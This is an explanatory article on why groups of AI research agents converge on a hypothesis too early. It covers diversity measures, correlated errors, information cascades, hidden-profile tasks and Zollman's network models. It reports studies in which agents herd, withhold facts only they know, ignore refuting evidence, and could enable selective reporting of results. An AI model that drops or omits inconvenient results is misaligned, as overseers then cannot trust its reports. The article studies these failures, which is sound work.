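# Keeping minority hypotheses alive in groups of AI research agents

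## What a research swarm is and how its diversity is measured

A research swarm is a group of AI agents that work in parallel on one research problem and can share findings. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It writes code, runs it, reads the result and decides what to do next. Swarms vary widely in size. *The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) used five agents. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026).

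*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the modern idea of a machine that does science to Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam kept an explicit list of competing hypotheses, gave each a probability, ran experiments chosen to distinguish between them, and revised the probabilities. A swarm of language models usually keeps no such list. Its closest equivalent to a probability is the number of agents working on a hypothesis, which can fall to zero for reasons that have little to do with evidence. The group may then settle on one line of research while its rivals remain almost untested.

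### The research loop

The Station is a fairly complete example of the loop. An agent proposes a hypothesis, usually that some change of method will raise a measured score. It writes and submits code to test the hypothesis, and the system runs the code in a sealed environment and returns the score. The agent then posts its findings for the other agents, reads theirs, and picks its next step. No central manager assigns the work. The shared record is an open forum and an archive of papers, and a separate reviewer agent decides which papers enter the archive. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, work in much the same way, with a forum and a shared store of code.

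A single agent can run most of this loop alone. In the autoresearch program of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, as VentureBeat describes it, one agent edits a training script, trains a small model for about five minutes, then keeps the edit if the model's error falls and undoes it otherwise. Karpathy wants the next version to resemble a research community more than a single doctoral student, according to Fortune (2026). Many such agents become a swarm when they post their results and read one another's. Sharing spares agents from repeating one another's failures, and it also lets one agent's result influence what all the others try.

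### Where a hypothesis can disappear

Agents never propose some hypotheses. Language models learn largely from published work, and journals seldom print the approaches that researchers tried and dropped, as Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. Agents can criticise and rank one another's ideas later in the loop, but this does not add the missing hypotheses, because ranking only reorders what the model has already produced.

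Other hypotheses are listed but never tested, because experiments cost much more than proposals. Whether a hypothesis is tested depends partly on when agents think of it. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) notes that agents in current systems think up ideas either in a brief step before the experiments or between experiments, as the next change to a program that already works. With a brief step at the start, one early ranking decides which ideas are tested. Ideas that arise between experiments are probably more likely to be small edits to the working program, since a rival approach would need a new program.

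Agents drop more hypotheses after a weak first result. Karpathy's agent undoes a change after one disappointing run, which is reasonable for a small adjustment but harsh for a new line of research. The score depends on the code, the settings and some luck as well as the hypothesis. Wen and colleagues give the example of a training run that fails because its numerical updates grow out of control. A search procedure that uses only the score might drop the whole direction, while an agent that reads the training logs could correct the setting and rerun the test.

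A hypothesis can also survive its tests and still be left out of the final report. Bisht and colleagues warn that automated systems could greatly increase selective reporting, since they can produce confirming results faster than reviewers can check them. In a swarm, the omission harms later research as well as the report, because agents that read the shared record start their next round without the missing result. Even sensible review standards can exclude hypotheses. The Station's reviewer asks for extensive experiments, so a promising idea with only one limited test stays out of the archive, though its author can still raise it on the forum.

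Full logs help with three of these losses by showing which proposals were never tested, which lines of inquiry stopped early and which results the report left out, but not with the loss of a hypothesis that no agent proposed.

### Exploring and exploiting

A *minority hypothesis* is a hypothesis or line of research that few members of the group favour or pursue at a given time. The term refers only to how much support the hypothesis has, so a minority hypothesis may be right or wrong. *Early consensus* is agreement on one hypothesis before the evidence is strong enough to rule out its rivals. For example, nine agents have reached early consensus if they agree because the first good score happened to come from one approach, but not if they agree after a decisive experiment. *Transient diversity* is variety of approaches that lasts long enough to test the rivals and then gives way to agreement.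 The eventual agreement also matters, because a group that never agrees keeps running tests it no longer needs.

The standard way to think about how long the variety should last is the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. Someone must choose repeatedly between options with unknown rewards, and learning about one option means giving up a turn on another. Using a turn to learn is called exploration, and using it on the option that looks best is called exploitation.

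Suppose method A succeeds in half of all trials. Method B is new, and there is a 30 percent chance that its success rate is 70 percent and a 70 percent chance that it is only 20 percent. B's expected success rate is therefore 35 percent, compared with 50 percent for A, so A is the better choice if only one trial is left.

With 100 trials left, however, it is better to test B first, even though B is probably worse than A. Ten trials of B yield 1.5 fewer successes on average than ten trials of A, because the expected success rates are 0.35 and 0.50. If those ten trials reveal which kind of method B is, there is a 30 percent chance of learning that it is the good kind. Using B for the remaining 90 trials would then yield 18 more successes than A, so the expected gain is 5.4 successes. With fewer than 35 trials in all, the expected gain would be smaller than the 1.5 successes lost by testing.

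An agent that always takes the option with the best record so far misses this. Even if B is good, its first trial fails 30 percent of the time. After such a failure, B has no successes in one attempt, so the agent goes back to A and collects no new data on B to correct the mistake. Overrating B does less damage, because the agent keeps using B and soon discovers the error. An option underrated because of bad luck therefore tends to stay underrated. In a swarm that shares everything, one unlucky trial can turn every agent away from an option at once. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this danger in a model of scientific communities.

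### Three measures of diversity

Operators need a numerical measure of a swarm's diversity to see whether it is narrowing too soon. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) distinguishes three ways agents can differ: the randomness in their output, the perspective they bring, and the model underneath. Agents that differ in all three may still pursue the same idea, so the usual measures are based on the ideas themselves rather than the number of different kinds of agent.

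*Shannon entropy* starts from categories. Someone, or some model, sorts each agent's current idea into a category, and pᵢ is the share of agents in category i. The entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when all agents are in one category and highest when they are spread evenly. Wen and colleagues had the language model Claude sort ideas into eleven families of method, such as self-training, data filtering and "other", and computed the entropy across the agents active at each step. Eleven equally popular families would give 3.46 bits, but nine agents can fill at most nine families, so their maximum is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. The maximum for five agents is 2.32 bits, so entropy figures from swarms of different sizes are not directly comparable.

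If seven of the nine agents then move to one category and one agent remains in each of two others, the shares become 7/9, 1/9 and 1/9. The large category contributes 0.28 bits and each small one contributes 0.35, for a total of about 0.99 bits.

*Mean pairwise distance* does without categories. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, placing texts of similar meaning close together. The similarity s of two texts is usually the cosine of the angle between their lists, and their distance is 1 − s. The measure averages this distance over all pairs of n ideas:

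D = 2/(n(n−1)) · Σ (1 − sᵢⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

The *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, also starts from similarities but returns an effective number of distinct items. It puts the similarities of all pairs into an n × n table K, with 1 for each item's similarity to itself, divides the table by n, and takes its eigenvalues λᵢ. These are numbers that add up to one and show how the variation divides among independent directions. The score is

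VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

When ideas within a category are identical and ideas in different categories have nothing in common, the eigenvalues are the category shares, and the Vendi score equals 2 to the power of the entropy in bits. The 7–1–1 split then has 2.0 effective ideas. The table compares it with four other groups of nine agents.

| Ideas in the group | Entropy (bits) | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score |
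|---|---|---|---|
| Nine unrelated ideas, one agent each | 3.17 | 1.00 | 9.0 |
| Three unrelated ideas, split 7–1–1 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 2.0 |
| Two unrelated ideas, split 5–4 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| Nine categories, every pair of ideas 0.5 similar | 3.17 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| Nine categories, every pair of ideas 0.9 similar | 3.17 | 0.10 | 1.6 |

Entropy is the same for nine unrelated ideas as for nine near-copies with different labels. Mean pairwise distance is, oddly, higher for two unrelated ideas (0.56) than for nine half-related ones (0.50), while the Vendi score is 2.0 for the two and 5.0 for the nine. Mean pairwise distance also levels off as the number of ideas grows, as Friedman and Dieng show. In a large group, going from two equally common unrelated ideas to four raises it from about 0.5 to 0.75, and going on to eight raises it only to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles each time.

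Entropy and the Vendi score are nearly the same for nine agents split 7–1–1 across three hypotheses as for nine split 5–4 across two, even though each minority hypothesis has only one agent in the first group and the minority hypothesis in the second has four. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of measures, with a parameter called the order that sets how much weight rare items get. Order 0 counts every hypothesis equally, regardless of its share, and gives 3 for the 7–1–1 group and 2 for the 5–4 group. Order 2 gives more weight to well-supported hypotheses, and the scores become 1.6 and 2.0. Reporting the number of agents on each hypothesis beside the score is simpler and loses less information.

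Tests of these measures mostly favour the Vendi score over average distance. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 items. They separately varied the number of categories, how evenly items were spread across them, and how far apart the categories were. They advise against using average distance because several other measures did better on all three tests. Graph Entropy, which first builds a network from the embeddings, performed best overall, followed by the Vendi score. The results also depended on the embedding model, as average distance responded weakly to the number and evenness of categories with one model but reasonably well with another.

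*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied research proposals written by groups of agents, which are closer to a swarm's output. Five experts judged which of two sets of proposals was more diverse. The Vendi score agreed with them in 87 percent of cases and average distance in 81 percent, so the popular measure may work better on proposals than its record elsewhere suggests.

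### What the measures miss

Agents often give new names to old ideas. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on real AI research problems, includes a task on continual learning, in which a model must learn new things without forgetting earlier ones. The agents produced four methods for it, all of which combined small trainable add-ons to the model with a penalty for changing the parts that mattered most before. Counting method names would give four ideas where a careful sorter would find one. Embeddings catch some of this repetition, but they also respond to wording, so Chen and colleagues separately checked for overlapping phrases. Categories can hide real differences, since two unrelated ideas filed under "other" count as the same.

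Ideas can also differ in ways that do not affect the result. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents independently analysed the same stock-exchange data and made many different choices. For each hypothesis, one choice mattered most, explaining up to 95 percent of the variance in the agents' estimates. Where the figure is that high, two agents that agree on that choice can differ in every other respect and still report nearly the same number. One remedy is to compare ideas by their results instead of their wording. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on financial research, measures how alike their candidate ideas are by the correlation among them. This works only after the agents have built something to compare, so it cannot guide the choice of what to build.

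For minority hypotheses, the most important difference is between ideas proposed and ideas tested. Chen and colleagues scored written proposals, and no one ran the experiments in them. Wen and colleagues tracked the entropy of what working agents were pursuing at a given moment. This comes closer to measuring testing, but it counts an agent on its first short trial the same as one that has spent days on a method. The same formula can be applied to experiments instead of agents. If nine agents propose nine unrelated ideas, the entropy of the proposals is 3.17 bits. If the swarm then spends 92 of its next 100 runs on one idea and a single run on each of the others, the entropy of the runs is 0.64 bits. All nine ideas appear in the log as tested, although one run is rarely enough to tell a good method from a bad one.

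## Why AI agents agree too early

AI agents agree too early for two reasons. Agents that run on the same model, or on models with similar training, tend to favour the same hypotheses before seeing each other's work. Communication then increases agreement, because agents copy each other's choices and leave out facts that only one of them knows. An operator needs to know which of these is causing the agreement, because cutting communication doesn't change the hypotheses agents favour at the start, and mixing different models doesn't stop them from copying each other.

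### The same favourites from the start

Bisht and colleagues measured how much hypotheses from 12 Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI models overlapped at the start. Each model read the full text of a research paper and proposed one new hypothesis that went beyond it, without seeing the other models' answers. Each model did this ten times for each of 50 materials science papers and 52 biology papers.

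On the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.72 between two hypotheses from the same model and 0.64 between two from different providers' models. On the biology papers, the figures were 0.76 and 0.69. Hypotheses about different papers scored much lower (0.39 and 0.30), so the embedding similarity did distinguish between ideas.

By the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains, ten materials science hypotheses from a single model counted as 2.9, and ten from ten different models counted as only 3.6. In biology the score rose from 2.6 to 3.1. Even ten hypotheses about ten different papers scored only 6.5 in materials science and 7.4 in biology, so those scores are more realistic upper limits than ten. Switching from one model to ten closed about a fifth of the gap to that limit in materials science and a tenth in biology.

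Part of this overlap may come from the task. The prompt asked for a hypothesis grounded in a gap or open question in the paper, and many papers name only a few. Human scientists given the same instructions might have converged too, but the experiment had no human group. Bisht and colleagues attribute the overlap to training, because models learn from much the same literature and developers then adjust them toward answers that human raters prefer, which earlier research found to reduce variety. Their results fit this explanation but do not test it. A test would compare the same models before and after the adjustment.

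In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) compared agents with human scientists. They chose 155 research areas in 12 fields, from pancreatic cancer treatment to offshore wind power, and repeatedly drew sets of five related papers from each area. Five language models proposed ideas based on these sets. Each model worked in five set-ups, ranging from a single prompt to a tournament in which agents ranked and revised rival hypotheses. The first version of the study covered 37,802 ideas, and the current one covers 219,655.

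Within a research area, the mean pairwise distance was 0.554 between the agents' ideas and 0.599 between human papers. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, so mixing models closed about a third of the gap. Asking for originality did not help much. The Agent Laboratory set-up prompted its agents to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before", but its ideas were the most alike of the five set-ups (0.541).

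The gap between 0.554 and 0.599 is small, and average distance is a weak measure of diversity. The study's design may also exaggerate the gap, because each agent blended five papers into one idea, which probably pulls ideas toward the middle of a field, while the human figure comes from individual papers. More tellingly, Tang and Yang found that about 90 percent of the agents' ideas included a method absent from the five starting papers, but only 10.5 percent posed a new research question. A group of such agents would try many ways to answer one question but seldom ask a different one.

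Ideas from separate copies of one model overlap even more than ideas that a single copy writes in a list. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, diversity fell sharply when each idea came from a separate session. This is probably because a model writing a list can see its earlier items and avoid repeating them. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that the usual novelty checks would miss this problem because they score one idea at a time. A thousand ideas can each look new compared with the published literature even if they all follow a few templates.

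Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of agents making the same choices. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of changes to the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic also asked a swarm of agents to each build something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself, and agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

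These are anecdotes rather than measured rates, and a shared branch name does little harm. The choice of projects is closer to research because the agents could choose almost anything and talk to one another. Most still picked one of two things. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and do not all run on its Claude models.

### How much agreement is worth

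Agents that start alike also tend to go wrong alike. *Correlated errors* are mistakes that several agents make together, so that their agreement carries less evidence than it seems to. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the size of the loss. Suppose n agents estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance σ², and r is the average correlation between the errors of two agents. The variance of the group's average error is then

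(σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)r)

A group of m agents with independent errors would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent agents that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, one hundred agents are worth 100/30.7, or about 3.3 independent ones. Ten agents are already worth 2.7, so the other ninety add little more than half an independent agent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that when r is positive, the equivalent number of independent agents can never exceed 1/r. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains that the formula is exact for an average of raw errors only if every agent's errors have the same variance, so figures for mixed groups are approximate.

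Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r between nine language models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was between 0.33 and 0.39. On the set with the highest correlation, the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of its questions, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such question would be expected. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent accuracy by majority vote, while the real panel reached 72 percent. Kohli could attribute only 7 to 14 percent of that gap to some questions being hard for every model.

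Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 openly available models to judge factual claims and found a correlation of about 0.25 between their written answers. They also trained simple classifiers to read each model's judgment from its internal activity. Measured this way, the correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families, so mixing families lowered it somewhat. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a higher correlation, about 0.52, for five models that sorted software packages. The highest correlations come from a single model rating the same item repeatedly, and range from 0.50 to 0.93 in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025).

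| Models compared | r | Independent agents that 100 would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| One model, repeated ratings (*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*) | 0.50–0.93 | 1.1–2.0 |
| Five models, software packages (*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*) | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.33–0.39 | 2.5–3.0 |
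| Fifteen open models, written answers (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.25 | 3.9 |

All of these values come from questions with short, fixed answers. The correlation could be higher or lower on an open research problem, where it is much harder to measure because nobody knows the answer yet. Agents that run experiments also learn things that were not in their training, so their errors may become less correlated as results come in, unless they all rely on the same flawed test.

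Better models will not necessarily help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that, among 349 models on one public leaderboard, more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Two models gave the same answer to roughly 60 percent of the questions that both got wrong, according to the summary in Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*. On a second leaderboard, one pair of models from different companies with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions they both missed.

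When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can discard a correct minority answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model at 90.5 percent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. So on about one question in seven, some model had the right answer but the majority vote was wrong. Some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, so no voting rule could have recovered them all.

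### How a cascade starts

Agents with no shared favourite can still settle on one by watching each other. In an *information cascade*, agents decide one after another, and at some point each can reasonably follow the earlier choices regardless of its own evidence. Economists described the mechanism in two 1992 papers, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch.

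Suppose hypotheses A and B are equally likely at first, and B is true. Each agent runs one private test, which points to the true hypothesis two times out of three. The agents announce in turn which hypothesis they favour, without sharing their test results. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) used private clues of the same reliability in one task, where a language model chose between two diagnoses after seeing one symptom and the decisions of up to three advisers.

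1. Agent 1's test points to A, by bad luck, and agent 1 announces A.
2. Agent 2 can infer that the first test pointed to A. Its own test also points to A, again by bad luck, so it announces A. Had its test pointed to B, the evidence would have been even, and we can assume that an agent then follows its own test.
3. Agent 3's test points to B. Each test doubles the odds of the hypothesis it points to, so two tests for A and one for B leave A ahead by 2 to 1. Agent 3 announces A.
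4. Agent 4 knows that agent 3 would have announced A whatever its test showed, so that announcement tells agent 4 nothing. It has the same information as agent 3 had, plus its own test, and it also announces A. So does every agent after it.

The first two tests are both misleading with probability 1/9 and both correct with probability 4/9. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two agents start over. The group therefore ends up on the wrong hypothesis one time in five, however many agents join later. If 100 agents posted their test results and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

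Every agent in this example reasons correctly, but the group fails because agents see each other's announcements and not the tests behind them. Research swarms usually share scores as well as opinions, which should make this pure form of cascade less common. But agents that think A is ahead may still stop testing B, as in the bandit example.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, looked for cascades in song recommendations. Their agents took turns looking through 48 unfamiliar song titles, choosing four, reading the lyrics and deciding which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one population of 1,440 agents worked without seeing other agents' choices. Sixteen further populations of 720 agents saw a running count of recommendations, and eight of these also saw the most popular songs at the top of the list.

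For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents in the populations with sorted lists predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to isolated agents did. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design also followed the crowd, but in 15 of 16 groups their later choices moved back toward the songs that people liked independently. The models did not consistently recover in this way. The comparison is rough because people listened to the music and chose how many songs to try. The agents' limit of four songs also gave popularity a lot of influence. When agents could read twelve, herding weakened but did not disappear.

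More capable models herded less. When lists were sorted by popularity, GPT-5 strayed from its independent choices about as far as people did, while the small model Gemma 3 4B strayed more than eight times as far. *Steering the Herd* (2025) reports the opposite of herding. Its language-model agents overreacted to private evidence against their prior beliefs, so they needed stronger public support than an ideal reasoner would before joining a cascade. The tasks may explain the difference, because a clear private signal is harder to overlook than a vague impression of a song title.

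The song experiment also suggests that operators can tell cascades from shared favourites by rerunning a swarm from scratch on the same problem. When Hashemi and colleagues randomly split the isolated agents into two halves, both favoured nearly the same songs, but populations of the same model that could see the counts ended up with different favourites. A cascade is therefore an unlikely cause if the swarm picks the same hypothesis every time, while a winner that changes from run to run probably depends on early luck.

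### Facts that only one agent knows

Discussion can also fail because agents do not mention what they know. Psychologists study this with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option and each decisive fact is known to only one member.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents must choose where to evacuate: West City, East Town or North Hill. They all know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, beyond a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that there is a mudslide on its walking trails. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a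 supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has blocked the truck. Each fact looks minor without the other in its pair, but the first pair rules out the bridge and the second rules out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

Anthropic ran tasks of this kind with groups of four agents and two options, in scenarios such as hiring, investment and buying property. It ran 400 episodes with each model. In groups of the best model, Mythos 5, a majority chose the right option in about 85 percent of episodes, compared with 17 to 36 percent for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. If four agents voted at random, at least three would choose the right option in 31 percent of episodes, so groups of the weaker models did about as well as random voters or worse. Discussion had drawn them to the option that the shared facts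 supported.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap across 15 models and 65 tasks. Groups reached 30.1 percent accuracy, while single agents with all the facts reached 80.7 percent. When each agent had to post all its information in its first message, accuracy on a set of 18 tasks rose from 4 to 93 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 98 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could reason well enough once the facts were shared, so their problem was failing to share them.

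Longer discussions did not reliably fix this. On three tasks with GPT-4.1, accuracy rose to 23 percent after 15 rounds, then fell to 13 percent after 20. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. However, the groups worked on different tasks, and a group of seven has more scattered facts to put together.

Human groups have the same weakness. A 2012 meta-analysis, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found that people spend much more of a discussion on facts they all know than on facts only one of them knows. In a research swarm, a fact known to only one agent might be an odd line in a training log or a bug that spoiled the only test of a rival hypothesis. An agent that posts only its final score leaves such facts out, while every agent has already read the literature that made the leading hypothesis popular.

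### Do agents agree because they are right?

Agreement among AI agents carries some information, but less than agreement among independent judges would. In Kohli's main test, the nine models were right on 90.9 percent of the questions where they were unanimous, compared with 72 percent for the majority vote overall. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99 percent of their unanimous answers. This gap weakens the objection that competent agents should converge on the hypothesis the evidence favours, and that a swarm wastes runs if it keeps testing the rivals.

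*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether a model's repeated answers to a question are more likely to be correct when they agree. Agreement correlated with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but only modestly, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. On most graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time, and 48 percent of these consistent answers were wrong. In a smaller check, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions that both missed, about twice the rate expected by chance.

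A few of these questions may have faulty answer keys, in which case the models gave the same correct answer and were marked wrong. GPT-4.1 is also an old model by late 2026, and newer models get more such questions right. That is only partly reassuring for research, because a swarm works on problems its models cannot already answer.

For research ideas, the evidence is mixed. If agents narrow their search to the most promising areas, their ideas should resemble highly cited papers. Tang and Yang estimated each idea's impact from the citations of the 20 most similar human papers. The agents' ideas scored 0.387 on average, compared with 0.492 for later human work on the same topics. GPT-5.4's ideas were the most concentrated of any model's, yet they scored about the same as the human papers (0.472 and 0.464), so narrowing did not visibly lower their estimated impact. However, the measure is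 crude. When Tang and Yang tested it on human papers, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.155 with the papers' own citations, and citations themselves favour popular topics.

Agents' mistakes would be better evidence of why they agree. If they agreed only because they were right, their wrong answers should differ, and the shared wrong answers on Colombian law are evidence against that. An operator can also ask each agent privately for its favourite hypothesis before any experiment. If the agents already agree, the swarm's own results cannot be the reason. They may still be right, because they may have good grounds from the literature, but their agreement then adds little to the evidence already in the literature.

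Agents that agree because of the evidence should change their minds when new evidence contradicts them. In an analysis of more than 25,000 agent runs that Bisht and colleagues cite, agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26 percent. A more precise test would give a swarm a simulated problem in which the popular hypothesis is false by design, then count how many results it takes for the agents to abandon it.

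On a real problem nobody knows the truth in advance, but an operator could still estimate how often early agreement hides a better hypothesis. The operator would pick some projects at random and give the leading rival as many runs as the favourite. The estimate is the share of those projects in which the rival overtakes the favourite. If that almost never happens, the early agreement was mostly sound.

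## Why a group can learn more when its members disagree for a while

A neglected hypothesis can overtake the favourite only if somebody keeps testing it. When all the members of a group see the same results and pick whatever looks best, often nobody tests it, even if each member reasons well. Kevin Zollman published a computer model of this problem in 2007 and a fuller one in 2010. In his simulations, groups whose members saw fewer of one another's results took longer to settle on a method but chose the better one more often. Later work found that this advantage of sparse communication is fragile, though the broader idea that a group should disagree for a while before it agrees has held up better.

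### Zollman's model

A group of simulated scientists chooses between two methods, such as two treatments for the same disease. This is a bandit problem with many players who learn from one another. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) traces the set-up to the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In the 2010 version, one method succeeds in 50 percent of trials and the other in 49.9 percent, but the scientists don't know either figure.

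Each scientist's belief about a method is a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape, and they work like counts of past successes and failures. The scientist's estimate of the success rate is

α / (α + β)

A larger total α + β makes the curve narrower and the belief harder to shift. The model draws every starting α and β at random between 0 and 4, so the scientists begin with weak and varied opinions. Each round then has three steps:

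1. Each scientist picks the method with the higher estimate and runs 1,000 trials of it.
2. Each scientist sees the results of those trials and of the trials that its neighbours in the communication network ran.
3. For every batch of n trials with s successes, the scientist adds s to that method's α and n − s to its β.

After 10,000 rounds, Zollman counted a group as successful only if every member had settled on the better method.

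The scientists update their beliefs correctly by the rules of probability, but they choose short-sightedly, never trying a method they think is worse just to learn about it. Zollman thought this realistic because scientists' careers depend on current success, and because each scientist can leave the unpromising tests to colleagues. Everyone learns from such a test, but only the tester bears the likely worse result. Under this rule, as in the earlier bandit example, a method a scientist underrates tends to stay underrated.

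Zollman compared three networks. In a cycle, each scientist sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel adds a central scientist who is linked to everyone, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. Scientists found the better method most often in the cycle and least often in the complete network. Zollman also simulated every possible network of six scientists and found that, on average, more links led to faster agreement and more errors.

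The errors come from noise. In 1,000 trials of a method that works half the time, luck typically moves the observed rate by about 1.6 percentage points, which is 16 times the real difference between the two methods. In a complete network, a misleading batch reaches everyone in the same round and can turn the whole group away from the better method, and then nobody collects more data on it. In a cycle, the same batch reaches only three people.

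### Fifteen trials, pooled or apart

A smaller example shows how sharing can improve every individual judgment and still harm the group. A new method succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the old one is known to succeed 50 percent of the time. Three groups each run five trials of the new method. They start from a uniform prior (α = β = 1), which treats all success rates as equally likely, and drop the new method if its estimated success rate is below 50 percent.

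After s successes in five trials, a group's estimate is (1 + s)/7. This is below one half when s is 2 or less, which happens with probability

0.4⁵ + 5 · 0.6 · 0.4⁴ + 10 · 0.6² · 0.4³ = 0.317

If the groups work apart, the probability that all three drop the method is 0.317³, or 0.032. If they pool their results, they have the same data and the same rule, so they all drop the method when the estimate, (1 + s)/17, is below one half. This happens when there are seven or fewer successes in 15 trials, which has a probability of 0.213.

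Pooling therefore cuts each group's chance of a wrong decision from 0.317 to 0.213. But pooling also makes it more than six times as likely that nobody is left working on the better method.

Separation helps only if the groups keep testing while apart. If they had compared notes right after their five trials, they would have had the same 15 results as before. Suppose instead that each group that still favors the method runs five more trials on its own before all three pool their results. They then drop the method 15 percent of the time. Groups that pool from the start, and run another 15 trials together if the first 15 go well, have dropped it by the end of the second round 24 percent of the time. Both plans use about 26 trials of the new method on average, so the difference comes from when the groups share their results.

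Separation also protects bad hypotheses. If the new method's true success rate is only 40 percent, the probability that at least one group keeps it after the first five trials is 0.682 when the groups are separate, compared with 0.213 when they pool their results. Whether separation is worthwhile depends on how often the neglected hypothesis is better and on the resources the extra trials use.

### Stubbornness, and too much of it

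Zollman found that making the scientists harder to persuade also protects the better method. For example, two scientists might both rate a method at 50 percent, one with α = β = 2 and the other with α = β = 2,000. If both see 530 successes in 1,000 trials, the first scientist's estimate rises to 53.0 percent and the second's to only 50.6 percent. A few unlucky batches will not make the second scientist give up a method, however many colleagues report them.

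Zollman raised the upper limit for the starting values of α and β in groups of seven. With a limit of 1,000, the results were much the same as before. Near 3,000, the three networks performed about equally well, but a little worse than the best network did at much lower or higher limits. With still higher limits, the order reversed, and the complete network became the most reliable by far.

Stubbornness and sparse communication each helped alone, but together they did harm. Stubborn scientists need a lot of evidence to change their minds, and sparse networks give them less of it. A member of a cycle sees at most three batches of evidence per round, while a member of a seven-person complete network sees seven. Many of the stubborn, sparsely connected groups were still divided over which method was better after 10,000 rounds. This is why Zollman emphasizes that diversity should be *transient*.

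### Thirty years of ulcer research

Zollman's historical example is research into the cause of peptic ulcers. In the late nineteenth century, some physicians blamed bacteria and others blamed stomach acid, and for decades both hypotheses had supporters and some evidence. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria, and concluded that earlier sightings came from contaminated samples. Most researchers dropped the bacterial hypothesis. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, poorly. A silver stain would have shown it, but at the time people used silver stains mainly for nerve tissue.

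Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall published the finding in 1984. Colleagues were sceptical, partly because of Palmer's study. Marshall eventually drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and recovered with antibiotics. He and Warren shared a Nobel Prize in 2005.

As far as anyone can tell, Palmer did honest work and the scientists who believed it were reasonable. Zollman suggests that scientists might have learned the truth sooner if fewer of them had read the study, or if supporters of the bacterial hypothesis had been more stubborn. If both had been true, however, scientists might still disagree about the hypothesis.

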